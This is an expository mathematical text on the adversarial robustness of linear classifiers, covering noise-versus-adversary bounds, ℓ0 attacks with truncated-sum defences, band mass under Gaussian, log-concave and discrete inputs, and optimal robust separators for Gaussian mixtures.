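Fawzi and colleagues prove bounds that hold in every dimension. They define a separator's robustness to noise as the largest η at which a random perturbation changes the predicted label with probability at most α, averaged over the inputs. Let ρ_noise be this average, and let ρ_adv be the average ℓ2 distance to the hyperplane. For α below 1/12,

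√d ρ_adv / √(2 ln(2/α)) ≤ ρ_noise ≤ √d ρ_adv / √(1 − 12α).

The noise moves the input to a point on a sphere of radius η around it, and the predicted class changes if that point lies beyond the hyperplane. The proof bounds the size of the spherical cap formed by these points, which covers at most a fraction 2 exp(−t²d/(2η²)) of the sphere. Setting this expression equal to α and solving for η gives the lower bound, and a matching lower estimate of the cap's size gives the upper bound.

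The paper's example is the separator that adds up all the pixels to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones. With d = 2,500 and α = 0.01, the theorem shows that noise must be at least 15 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. A sharper form of the upper bound puts the factor below 35, and the normal approximation puts it at about 21.

Fawzi and colleagues also measured both kinds of robustness for linear support vector machines, on images scaled to ℓ2 length 1:

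| Task | d | Adversarial perturbation | Random noise (α = 0.01) | Measured factor | 0.43√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 against 5 | 784 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, airplane against automobile | 3,072 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 23.8 |

The agreement is very good, given that the published lengths have only two decimals. In both tasks, the noise must be almost as long as the image to change 1% of the predictions, so a test with random noise would have made both classifiers look safe.

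An adversary restricted to a small random subspace can still succeed with a much smaller perturbation than random noise needs. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) let the adversary choose the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. Only the part of w in that subspace helps the adversary, and its squared length is about m/d of the total. The adversary therefore needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted adversary would. If m is 1% of d, this factor is 10, however large d is. When m is at least 250, the theorem's bounds on the squared factor are within about 30% of d/m with high probability.

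The factor of √d for pure noise is specific to ℓ2. When the noise comes uniformly from an ℓp ball, Franceschi and colleagues prove that it must be longer than the worst ℓp perturbation by a factor of order

d^(1/p) ‖w‖q / ‖w‖₂.

The ratio from the band's half-width appears again because it measures how much the adversary gains by aligning the perturbation with w. For equal weights, the factor is √d for every p. For a single nonzero weight, it is d^(1/p), which is d for ℓ1 noise but only 1 for ℓ∞ noise. The ℓ∞ noise moves the only relevant coordinate by a random amount between −η and η, so it is nearly as dangerous as the adversary. High dimension therefore protects a separator from ℓ∞ noise only if the separator uses many coordinates.

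### Changing a few coordinates without limit

Some adversaries, such as a forger who controls a few fields of a record, can change only a few coordinates but can change those by any amount. This constraint is usually written ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k, where ‖δ‖₀ counts the non-zero entries of δ. The count is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves it unchanged, so the formula for the half-width does not apply.

For a linear separator the outcome is simple. If any weight w_j is non-zero, setting

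δ_j = −(w·x + b)/w_j

and leaving every other coordinate alone puts the input exactly on the hyperplane. One coordinate is enough from any starting point, so the band is the whole space and the robust error is 1 for every k ≥ 1. Only a constant classifier, with w = 0, escapes, and its error is the share of the class it never predicts.

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) state in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* that every linear classifier has a robust error of ½ when the two classes are equally common. Under their definition, in which the adversary picks the worst change for each labelled input, ½ is correct only for the constant classifier.

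The result depends on each coordinate being free to change by any amount. If every coordinate must stay between 0 and 1, none can change by more than 1, as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) notes for images. Changing k pixels then lowers the score by at most the sum of the k largest weights. If the weights are equal, these changes move the input at most k/√d towards the hyperplane, or 0.36 for 10 pixels out of 784. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the guarantees of an earlier defence vanish as the limit on each pixel is relaxed.

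Delgosha and colleagues propose a nonlinear rule to defend against changes of unlimited size. It computes the products wᵢxᵢ, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and outputs the sign of the sum of the rest. Suppose k = 1 and the products are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and −1. The ordinary sum is 9, and the truncated sum is 7. If the adversary replaces the 3 with −1,000, the ordinary sum becomes −994. The truncated rule discards the −1,000 and one of the 2s, leaving a sum of 4, which is still positive, so the label does not change.

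No other change to a single coordinate does more damage here. In general, the adversary's best attack on a positive score is to make the k largest products very negative. The rule then discards these and the next k largest, leaving the d − 2k smallest of the original products. If their sum is positive, the prediction is safe. Delgosha and colleagues prove a looser bound that is easier to analyse. The truncated sum after the attack differs from the ordinary sum before it by at most 8k times the largest |wᵢxᵢ|.

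In one example, the two classes are equally common Gaussians with identity covariance and means ±μ, where every coordinate of μ is 1/√d. The Bayes classifier's natural error is Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159 in every dimension. Each product is at most of order √(log d / d), so truncation has little effect when k is well below √(d/log d). In that range, the truncated rule's robust error tends to the natural error of 0.159 as d grows.

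When k reaches √d log d, no classifier of any kind does better than guessing in the limit of large d. The adversary can randomly alter each coordinate just often enough that its distribution is the same under both labels. A single coordinate's two distributions already overlap almost completely, so this takes only about 0.8√d changes on average, or 80 when d = 10,000. The factor of log d allows for random variation in the number of changes.

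Truncation alone is not always enough. In another of their examples, the first coordinate of μ is d^(−1/3) and the others are of order d^(−1/2). The first coordinate is the most informative about the label, but a rule that relies on it tolerates only about d^(1/3) changes. Ignoring it raises the tolerance to about d^(1/2).

Finding the best set of coordinates to ignore takes a lot of computation. Beliaev and colleagues avoid that search by choosing the weights that minimize the truncated rule's robust error. This minimization can set a harmful coordinate's weight to zero. For Gaussian classes with independent coordinates, they prove that their rule tolerates as many changes as the best possible classifier, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d.

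Both results assume a known Gaussian distribution. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) drops that assumption. It proves that, for any distribution, minimizing the robust error on n training examples gives a truncated rule close to the best such rule, provided n is large compared with kd, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the learner can find the exact minimum but gives no efficient way to do so.

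## How the data distribution sets the mass in the band

An input may have thousands of coordinates, but the band mass depends on only one number computed from it. Let u = w/‖w‖₂ be the unit vector at right angles to the hyperplane, T = u·x the input's position along that vector, and t = −b/‖w‖₂ the position of the hyperplane. The input's Euclidean distance from the hyperplane is |T − t|, so

B_ε = P(t − a ≤ T ≤ t + a), where a = ε‖w‖q/‖w‖₂

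is the half-width that the norm determines. If T has a density f, the band mass is the area under f between t − a and t + a, which is at most 2a times the largest value of f there. Nothing else about the data matters for this separator. A different w gives a different T, though, so the same data can put very different masses in equally wide bands.

### Gaussian inputs

For standard normal inputs and a hyperplane through the origin, a band of half-width a has mass 2Φ(a) − 1. The normal density peaks at 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, so this mass is at most 0.80a, and it is close to this bound when a is small. At a = 0.5, the bound is 0.399 and the exact mass is 0.383. If the hyperplane is at distance t from the origin, the band mass is Φ(t + a) − Φ(t − a), or about 2aφ(t) for small a, where φ is the standard normal density.

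If the data are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, T has standard deviation σ = √(uᵀΣu), and the central band has mass 2Φ(a/σ) − 1. The mass depends on a/σ, the band's half-width relative to the spread of the data perpendicular to the hyperplane. Suppose two independent coordinates have standard deviations 2 and 0.1, and an ℓ2 adversary has ε = 0.1. The band around the hyperplane x₁ = 0, which cuts across the long axis of the data, has mass 0.040, while the band around x₂ = 0, which runs along that axis, has mass 0.683.

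### Log-concave inputs

A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function. *Statistical Active Learning Algorithms for Noise Tolerance and Differential Privacy* (2013) lists the Gaussian, logistic and exponential distributions as examples, along with the uniform distribution on any convex set. A distribution is isotropic if its mean is the origin and its covariance matrix is the identity. A scale condition like this is needed because shrinking all the data towards the hyperplane would put everything in the band.

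Projecting an isotropic log-concave distribution onto any subspace gives another one, as *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) records. T therefore has a log-concave density with mean 0 and variance 1. Such a density never exceeds 1, a known bound restated by Pinelis (2026), in *Exact bounds on the distribution function of isotropic log-concave distributions*. Hence

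B_ε ≤ 2a

for every hyperplane. The dimension does not appear, although for an ℓ∞ adversary it can return through a, which may be as large as ε√d.

The density bound holds because a log-concave density cannot have both a tall peak and a wide spread. The following argument is from Bobkov, Marsiglietti and Melbourne (2020), *Concentration functions and entropy bounds for discrete log-concave distributions*. Let the density peak at m with height H, and let p be the probability to the right of m. An exponential curve that starts at height H and decays to the right can be chosen to enclose the same probability p. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line and the density is concave, so once the density drops below the curve it stays below. The probability under the density is therefore concentrated closer to m than the probability under the curve, so the right side contributes at most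 2p³/H² to the mean of (T − m)². The left side similarly contributes at most 2(1 − p)³/H², so the total is at most 2/H². The mean of (T − m)² is at least the variance, which is 1, so H ≤ √2.

A finer argument lowers the constant from √2 to 1, which the one-sided exponential distribution attains. For symmetric log-concave densities, Bobkov and colleagues give a maximum of 1/√2, so the band mass is at most 1.42a.

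The bound 2a is very loose for hyperplanes far from the mean. Pinelis proves that P(T ≥ s) is at most about 0.681e^(−s) for every s ≥ 0, and that this constant is the smallest possible. The band mass is therefore below 0.8% if the near edge of the band is 4.5 from the mean. A hyperplane through the mean always has at least 1/e ≈ 37% of the inputs on each side. According to *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, the density of T is above a fixed positive constant within 1/9 of the mean, so the mass of a band near the mean is at least a constant multiple of a.

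That last property makes log-concavity a strong assumption about classification data, because it rules out a gap between the classes. Two well-separated Gaussian classes are each log-concave, but their mixture has two peaks and is not. The lower bound need not hold for a mixture of log-concave classes, but the upper bound still does. If T is log-concave with standard deviation at least σ within each class, its density is at most 1/σ in each class and hence in the mixture, so the band mass is at most 2a/σ.

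A result of Bobkov and colleagues implies a lower bound on band mass that holds for distributions of any shape. If T has variance 1, some hyperplane perpendicular to u has band mass at least a/√(a² + 3), which is 0.277 for a = 0.5. That hyperplane may be far from the separator in use.

### Data with gaps

*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) calls a distribution linearly r-separable if some linear separator has robust error 0 at radius r. Suppose T is uniform on two intervals, from −2 to −1 for label −1 and from 1 to 2 for label +1, with the classes equally likely. The band around the hyperplane T = 0 has mass 0 for a up to 1 and mass a − 1 for a from 1 to 2, and it covers the whole distribution once a reaches 2. The hyperplane classifies every point correctly, so the robust error equals the band mass.

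The hyperplane T = 0.9 also labels every input correctly, but its band reaches the data at a = 0.1. A band starts to contain inputs at the distance from its hyperplane to the nearest input. For a separator that makes no mistakes, this distance is at most half the gap between the classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the margin of a distribution as the largest such distance that any error-free linear separator achieves. They always measure it in ℓ2, even when the adversary's limit is in another norm. An ℓ∞ adversary can therefore cross a margin of 1 with ε = 0.1 if the separator that achieves it has 100 equal weights.

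### Inputs on the corners of a cube

When the inputs are discrete, the band mass grows in jumps as ε increases. For example, suppose 101 independent coordinates are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the separator takes a majority vote, so w = (1, …, 1) and b = 0. An ℓ∞ adversary can change the sum of the coordinates by up to 101ε, so the band contains the inputs whose sum is at most 101ε in absolute value. Because the sum is always odd, the band gains mass only when 101ε reaches an odd integer.

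| ε at which the mass jumps | Largest absolute sum in the band | Band mass from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1/101 ≈ 0.010 | 1 | 0.158 |
| 3/101 ≈ 0.030 | 3 | 0.309 |
| 5/101 ≈ 0.050 | 5 | 0.449 |
| 7/101 ≈ 0.069 | 7 | 0.574 |
| 9/101 ≈ 0.089 | 9 | 0.680 |
| 11/101 ≈ 0.109 | 11 | 0.768 |

At ε = 0.1 the adversary can change the sum by 10.1, enough to overturn a vote of 55 to 46. The band mass is 0.680, close to the 0.685 that the Gaussian formula gives for the same half-width. The adversary is allowed to leave the cube, for example by turning a 1 into 0.9. If it had to move from corner to corner, every change would have ℓ∞ length 2 and the attack would fail.

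Other weights give quite different band masses on the same inputs. A separator that uses only x₁ has no inputs in its band until ε reaches 1, when the band contains all of them. With weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, w·x takes equally spaced, equally likely values between −1 and 1, so the band mass is about ε. At ε = 0.1, the three separators have band masses of 0, about 0.1 and 0.68.

The first jump for the majority vote shrinks as coordinates are added. Bobkov and colleagues extend log-concavity to whole-number variables, a class that includes the number of +1s among independent coordinates. Their bound for symmetric distributions implies that two neighbouring counts have total probability at most 2/√(1.5 + 2V), where V is the variance of the count. Here V = 25.25, so the bound is 0.277, while the true value is 0.158. Since V = d/4, the first jump is at most of order 1/√d. A similar bound with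 a larger constant covers coordinates that favour one value.

### Densities that vanish or blow up at the hyperplane

In the smooth examples so far, halving a small ε roughly halved the band mass. This fails if the density of T tends to zero or infinity at the hyperplane. For example, if T has density ½(k + 1)|T|^k on the interval from −1 to 1, with k > −1, and the hyperplane is at T = 0, then the band from −a to a has mass exactly a^(k+1).

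| Density near the hyperplane | k | Band mass | Value at a = 0.01 | Effect of halving a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows like 1/√\|T\| | −½ | √a | 0.1 | Falls by 29% |
| Constant | 0 | a | 0.01 | Falls by 50% |
| Falls to zero in proportion to \|T\| | 1 | a² | 0.0001 | Falls by 75% |

The band mass measured at one radius is therefore a poor guide to the mass at other radii unless one knows the power. Blaschzyk and Steinwart (2016), in *Improved Classification Rates under Refined Margin Conditions*, call this power the margin exponent. A distribution has margin exponent α if the probability of lying within distance s of the Bayes classifier's boundary is at most (Cs)^α for some constant C. A large exponent means that little data lies near the boundary, and if there is a gap around the boundary with no data, the condition holds for every exponent. García and Petersen (2024), in *High-dimensional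 classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions*, use the same condition for neural networks. Both papers use it to show how fast a classifier's natural error falls with more training data, but it also bounds the mass in the Bayes classifier's band.

The exponent can differ between boundaries on the same data. With k = 1 in the table, moving the hyperplane from T = 0 to T = 0.5 changes the band mass from a² to a, a hundredfold increase at a = 0.01.

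### Uncertain labels are a separate matter

The Tsybakov condition looks much like the margin exponent, and the two share a name in parts of the literature. Let η(x) be the probability that input x has label +1, so that |2η(x) − 1| is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a certain label. The condition requires that

P(|2η(x) − 1| < s) ≤ C s^κ

for every s > 0. It limits how many inputs have nearly unpredictable labels, but it does not involve distance. *Improved Classification Rates for Localized SVMs* (2019) notes that κ also goes by "margin exponent", and prefers "noise exponent" because κ measures the amount of critical noise without locating it.

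*Beyond Tsybakov* (2025) gives an example in which the two conditions differ widely. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and η(x) = ½ + c x^β, with β > 0 and c between 0 and ½. The share of inputs with |2η − 1| ≤ s is (s/2c)^(1/β), so κ = 1/β can be any positive number with the inputs still uniform. A classifier that always predicts +1 is a Bayes classifier, and its band is empty for every ε.

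Setting η(−x) = 1 − η(x), with x now uniform between −1 and 1, extends the example to negative inputs and gives it a boundary. The Bayes threshold is then 0, and its band mass is a for every β. If every label is instead certain, the Tsybakov condition holds for every κ, but the band mass can grow as any power of a, or jump.

The exponents are related if unpredictable labels occur only near the boundary. Blaschzyk and Steinwart formalize this as (distance to the boundary)^γ ≤ c|2η(x) − 1|. An input with |2η − 1| < s then lies within (cs)^(1/γ) of the boundary. With margin exponent α, such inputs have probability at most a constant times s^(α/γ), so κ can be at least α/γ. In the extended example, α = 1 and γ = β give the correct value, 1/β.

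### How fast the robust error starts to grow

Because R_ε = P(M ≤ ε), the robust error grows at a rate equal to the density of M. If that density, f_M, is continuous at zero, then for small ε

R_ε ≈ R₀ + ε f_M(0), where f_M(0) = (‖w‖q/‖w‖₂) f(t).

The first factor comes from the norm and the second from the data, and neither involves the labels. The separator is right with probability η just to one side of the hyperplane and 1 − η just to the other. If η is continuous, these probabilities add up to 1, so the boundary error is about half the band mass however noisy the labels are.

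When the labels come from the separator itself, η jumps from 0 to 1 at the hyperplane. The separator then classifies every point correctly, so the boundary error is the whole band mass. M has no density below zero, so f_M(0) in the formula must be the limit from above, which is twice as large.

The earlier two-Gaussian example with ‖μ‖₂ = 2 shows how small ε must be for the linear estimate to be accurate. There M is normal with mean 2 and variance 1, so f_M(0) = φ(2) = 0.054. At ε = 0.5 the linear estimate of the boundary error is 0.027, but the true value is 0.044, because the density of M rises from 0.054 at M = 0 to 0.130 at M = 0.5. Adding the next term of the expansion, ½ε²f_M′(0) = 0.0135, raises the estimate to 0.0405. At ε = 0.1 the linear estimate is 0.0054 and the true value is 0.0060.

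The estimate of the band mass, 2εf_M(0), is more accurate at ε = 0.5, where it gives 0.054 and the true mass is 0.061. The density is lower than f_M(0) on one side of the hyperplane and higher on the other, and these differences cancel to first order.

The linear estimate gets worse as the separator becomes more accurate. With ‖μ‖₂ = 4 and ε = 0.5, the true boundary error is three times the estimate. For separated data, the density at zero is 0, so the estimate is 0 for every ε, even when the adversary can move every point across the boundary.

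### Perimeter and surface area

The number f(t) is also the integral of the input density over the hyperplane, so it measures surface area weighted by density. Bungert and colleagues write the boundary error using a nonlocal perimeter. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that for general classifiers and Euclidean perturbations, this perimeter Gamma-converges to an integral over the decision boundary as the radius shrinks to zero. (Gamma-convergence is a kind of convergence designed for minimization problems.) If the class densities are continuous, the integrand is their sum weighted by class frequency, so for a hyperplane the integral is f(t).

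If the densities jump at the boundary, the limiting perimeter can be smaller than the one computed at the boundary. In one of their examples, rescaled here to total probability 1, the inputs are uniform on (−1, 1) and the label changes at 0. A threshold at 0 has boundary error ε and perimeter 1. Moving the threshold to δ > ε halves the perimeter, because the inputs just to its left are misclassified and no longer count towards the boundary error. Since δ can shrink to zero along with ε, the limiting perimeter is 1/2.

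Bungert and Stinson's formulas give a robust error of ε at threshold 0 and (δ + ε)/2 after such a shift, which is larger whenever δ > ε. The shift raises the natural error by more than it lowers the boundary error. This result contradicts Bungert and Stinson's description of the shift as reducing the adversarial cost.

For standard normal inputs, the surface measure without labels is the Gaussian surface area. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) defines it as the limit of the ℓ2 band mass divided by 2ε. For a linear separator it is φ(t), which is at most 0.399 in any dimension, and by Gaussian isoperimetry no other set of the same probability has a smaller surface area. Two Gaussian classes with ‖μ‖₂ = 2 have a surface density of 0.054 at the hyperplane between them, because most of the data lies farther from it.

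A limit at small radii does not bound the band mass at larger ones, so Lange and colleagues also use a constant K for which the band mass is at most Kε at every radius. For linear separators K could be 0.80, but they set it to at least 1 by convention. K is of order √(log m) for intersections of m halfspaces and of order d^(1/4) for arbitrary convex sets in d dimensions.

Polynomial classifiers can have far more mass in the band than linear ones. Lange and Vasilyan give the example of the sign of a product of k coordinates, which changes whenever one of them crosses zero. Its boundary consists of k hyperplanes, so its surface area is 0.399k. With k = 100 and ε = 0.01, its ℓ2 band holds 55% of the inputs, while the band of a single central hyperplane holds 0.8%.

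### Data on a low-dimensional subspace

Suppose the inputs all lie in a subspace with fewer than d dimensions, and let the weight vector be w = v + n, with v in the subspace and n orthogonal to it. Every input satisfies n·x = 0, so w·x = v·x, and n has no effect on predictions for unperturbed inputs. But n affects the attack, because the adversary can move inputs out of the subspace. The band consists of the inputs with |v·x + b| ≤ ε‖w‖q. Within the subspace, it extends a Euclidean distance of ε‖w‖q/‖v‖₂ on each side of the decision boundary.

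For an ℓ2 adversary this distance is ε/cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and the subspace. If the inputs are standard normal within the subspace and b = 0, the band mass is 2Φ(ε/cos θ) − 1. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.080 for θ = 0°, 0.159 for 60° and 0.749 for 85°. If the three separators share the same v, they make identical predictions on all unperturbed data, so they have the same natural error. The bound of 2a for isotropic log-concave inputs does not apply, because T has variance cos²θ instead of 1.

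Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by tilted boundaries of this kind. The effect occurs only if the adversary can leave the subspace. An ℓ2 adversary confined to the subspace can use only v, so the band extends ε on each side regardless of the tilt.

Dropping n gives the narrowest band against an unconfined ℓ2 adversary, but not always against other adversaries. If the data lie on the line through the origin and (1, 2), the weight vectors (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.5) agree on the score of every input. The first lies along the line and has the smaller ℓ2 norm, 0.447 against 0.5. But an ℓ∞ adversary can lower the first vector's score by 0.6ε and the second's by only 0.5ε, so the second has the narrower band against that adversary.

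Data that lie only approximately on a subspace limit the damage from tilting. If the data have standard deviation 0.1 instead of 0 in the other directions, the band mass at 85° falls from 0.749 to 0.550. But the variation off the subspace then affects the score, so the tilted separator's predictions differ slightly from those of the upright one.

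## The best linear separator for two Gaussian classes

The mass in the band depends on the separator. For two Gaussian classes, we can solve for the linear separator with the lowest robust error under any ℓp norm.

Suppose that inputs of class y = ±1 follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and the same invertible covariance matrix Σ. Any two Gaussian classes with a common invertible covariance take this form when the origin is placed midway between their means. Both labels have probability ½ until we consider unequal classes below. Theorists often use this mixture. For example, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) use it in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* to derive the accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers with and without an attack.

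### A formula for the robust error

Take a separator with weights w and no offset. In both classes, the score y w·x is normal with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The adversary wins when the score is at most ε‖w‖q, so

R_ε(w) = Φ((ε‖w‖q − w·μ) / √(wᵀΣw)).

When w·μ exceeds ε‖w‖q, an offset would not help, because it raises the scores of one class and lowers those of the other by the same amount, which adds more errors in the second class than it removes in the first. Otherwise, the formula gives an error of at least ½, which is no better than a constant classifier.

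The formula calls for a way to measure lengths relative to the noise. Write

‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is the largest value that w·v/√(wᵀΣw) can take for any w, and w = Σ⁻¹v attains it. Setting ε = 0 and v = μ gives the Bayes classifier, which has weights Σ⁻¹μ and natural error Φ(−‖μ‖_Σ). (Some papers write the Bayes weights as μ, which is correct only if μ is an eigenvector of Σ.)

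### Solving for the weights

To minimize R_ε(w), one has to maximize

(w·μ − ε‖w‖q) / √(wᵀΣw).

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, solve the problem by pairing it with one for the adversary. Suppose the adversary picks a single vector z with ‖z‖p ≤ ε, subtracts it from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. The classes are still Gaussian, but their means are now ±(μ − z). No separator can have an error below Φ(−‖μ − z‖_Σ) on these shifted classes. (The same holds for non-linear rules, which the next section takes up.) Every permitted z therefore gives a lower bound on the robust error, and the z that brings the means nearest to the origin gives the highest one. With

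α = min over ‖z‖p ≤ ε of ‖μ − z‖_Σ,

every separator has robust error at least Φ(−α).

One separator attains this bound. Let z be the minimizing shift, and set

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z).

Since z minimizes ‖μ − z‖_Σ over the ball, moving it towards any other point z′ of the ball cannot reduce this distance. Taking the derivative along that path gives w·z′ ≤ w·z. So no permitted perturbation lowers the score of w more than z does, and w·z = ε‖w‖q. The numerator of the ratio is then w·(μ − z) = α², the denominator is α, and the robust error is Φ(−α). When α is positive, every other direction has a higher robust error, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

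If ‖μ‖p ≤ ε, the adversary can move both means to the origin. The classes then have the same distribution, so α is 0 and the optimal robust error is ½.

When Σ = I and the adversary is ℓ2-bounded, the point of the ε-ball around μ closest to the origin lies in the direction of μ, so w is proportional to μ and α = ‖μ‖₂ − ε. Therefore, w = μ is the best linear separator in the earlier example, where ‖μ‖₂ = 2.

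### Small coordinates vanish, or large ones are capped

With Σ = I and an ℓ∞ adversary, the minimization splits into a separate problem for each coordinate. The adversary reduces the size of μᵢ by ε, or to zero if it is smaller than that. The best weights are what remains:

wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. Every coordinate whose mean is no larger than ε gets weight zero, and the remaining weights all shrink by the same amount, so the largest ones make up a larger share of the total than they do in the Bayes weights.

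If the coordinates are independent but have different variances σᵢ², each weight is divided by σᵢ² and the cut-off stays at ε. A coordinate with mean 0.19 and standard deviation 0.001 identifies the class almost perfectly, but at ε = 0.2 the best separator ignores it because the adversary can make its distribution the same in both classes.

This rule fails when the noise is correlated. For example, if μ = (1, 0) and the coordinates have unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes but helps cancel the noise in the first. At ε = 0.2 in ℓ∞, the best weights are proportional to (0.62, −0.52), with a robust error of 0.075. Dropping the second coordinate would raise the robust error to 0.212.

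Against an ℓ1 adversary, the best weights change in the opposite way. When Σ = I, the adversary does the most damage by reducing the largest coordinates of μ to a common level τ, chosen so that the reductions add up to ε. The best weights are then the coordinates of μ capped at τ. This agrees with the earlier finding that sparse weights suit ℓ∞ attacks and even weights suit ℓ1 attacks.

### The price of robustness in one example

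Let Σ = I, and let μ have one coordinate equal to 2 and a hundred equal to 0.2. The hundred weak coordinates together are as informative as the strong one, since 100 × 0.2² = 2². The Bayes weight vector is μ, which has length √8 ≈ 2.83, so the natural error is Φ(−2.83) = 0.0023.

Now suppose an ℓ∞ adversary can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.2. The Bayes weights have ‖w‖₁ = 22, so the adversary can lower the mean score by ε‖w‖₁ = 4.4, from 8 to 3.6. The robust error is then Φ(−3.6/√8) = 0.102. Soft-thresholding the Bayes weights by 0.2 leaves only the strong coordinate, with weight 1.8. The resulting separator has natural error Φ(−2) = 0.0228 and robust error Φ(−1.8) = 0.0359.

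Other separators lie between these two, giving the strong coordinate weight 1 and each weak coordinate weight c, with c between 0 and 0.1. Any linear separator with lower natural error than one of these has higher robust error. The second-to-last column gives the Euclidean half-width of the band.

| Weight c on each weak coordinate | Natural error | Half-width of band | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
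| 0 (robust optimum) | 0.0228 | 0.20 | 0.0359 |
| 0.02 | 0.0093 | 0.59 | 0.0388 |
| 0.05 | 0.0036 | 1.07 | 0.0537 |
| 0.1 (Bayes) | 0.0023 | 1.56 | 0.1015 |

The trade-off between natural and robust error varies a great deal along this curve. Raising c from 0 to 0.02 cuts the natural error by more than half and adds only 0.003 to the robust error. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 lowers the natural error by 0.0013 but nearly doubles the robust error. Someone who cares about both errors would probably avoid both ends of the curve.

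This is because at ε = 0.2 the adversary can exactly cancel the weak coordinates' contribution to the mean score, for any c. Their noise remains, so the robust error is Φ(−1.8/√(1 + 100c²)), but a small c adds very little noise.

An ℓ1 adversary with ε = 1 has the opposite effect on the same data. The cap on the weights is τ = 1, so the strong coordinate's weight falls from 2 to 1, while the weak ones stay at 0.2. Compared with the Bayes weights, this lowers the robust error from 0.0169 to 0.0127 and raises the natural error from 0.0023 to 0.0036.

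Bhagoji and colleagues point out that further increases in the ℓ∞ radius do less harm once the adversary has erased some coordinates. In the example, α falls from 2.83 to 1.80 as ε goes from 0 to 0.2, then falls by only one unit per unit of ε until it reaches zero at ε = 2. The rate of fall at any radius is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ for the best w, which is also the ratio that sets the half-width of the band. This ratio starts at 7.8 and drops to 1 when only one coordinate remains in use.

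### Equal signal, very different robustness

The natural error depends on μ and Σ only through the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio, 2‖μ‖_Σ, which is the distance between the two means in units of the noise. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate the theorem in the form used here and define an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, 2α, which is the distance that remains after the adversary's best shift. The optimal robust error is Φ(−α). In the example with one strong and a hundred weak coordinates, the ordinary ratio is 5.66 and the adversarial ratio is 3.6 at ε = 0.2.

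Dan and colleagues show with an example that the ordinary ratio does not determine the robust error. Let Σ = I, and let an ℓ∞ adversary have radius ε = 6/√d. In one problem, every coordinate of μ is 6/√d. In the other, the first coordinate is 6 and the rest are zero. Both have ‖μ‖₂ = 6, so both have a natural error of about one in a billion. In the first problem, ε equals every coordinate of μ, so the adversary can move both means to the origin and the optimal robust error is ½. In the second, it is Φ(−(6 − 6/√d)), which is only about 1.4 in a billion when d = 10,000 and ε = 0.06.

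The contrast is so extreme because the radius is exactly large enough to cancel the signal in the first problem. At half that radius, α is 3 in the first problem and the robust error is 0.0013. Few people would call such a classifier fragile, although its error is still a million times the error in the second problem.

### When one separator is best for both

With equally common classes, the Bayes weights are also the robust optimum when the adversary's best shift points along μ. The shift then shortens μ without turning it. In terms of norms the condition is that Hölder's inequality holds with equality for the Bayes weights and μ:

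(Σ⁻¹μ)·μ = ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖q ‖μ‖p.

If it holds, the same separator is optimal for every ε up to ‖μ‖p.

Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best shift is a multiple of μ, for every μ, when the adversary's ball has the same shape as the noise, meaning it consists of the z with ‖z‖_Σ ≤ ε. The familiar example is an ℓ2 adversary with noise that is equally strong in all directions.

For an ℓ2 adversary and general Σ, the condition holds only if μ is an eigenvector of Σ, so ℓ2 attacks can also cause a trade-off. Let μ = (2, 0.2), and let the coordinates be independent with standard deviations 1 and 0.1. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the coordinates are equally informative. However, an adversary with ε = 0.2 can shift the second mean to zero, but can only reduce the first from 2 to 1.8. The Bayes weights are (2, 20), with natural error 0.0023 and robust error 0.080. The robust optimum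 reduces the second weight from 10 times the first to about 1.6 times, which raises the natural error to 0.0110 and lowers the robust error to 0.0275.

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) derives the exact condition for an ℓ∞ adversary. Wherever the Bayes weight is non-zero, μᵢ must have the same sign as the weight, and |μᵢ| must equal a common value c ≥ ε. Wherever the weight is zero, |μᵢ| can be at most c. If the coordinates are independent, all the non-zero entries of μ must therefore have the same absolute value. When Σ = I, this equal-size requirement also applies to every other ℓp norm except ℓ2.

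Real data will almost never be that regular, so there is normally some trade-off. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends this point to a simplified transformer trained to classify Gaussian data under attack. For any ε > 0, the transformer's natural error stays above the Bayes error by a fixed amount even in an infinite-data limit, except in one special case. The proof relies on the robust weights not being a positive multiple of the Bayes weights.

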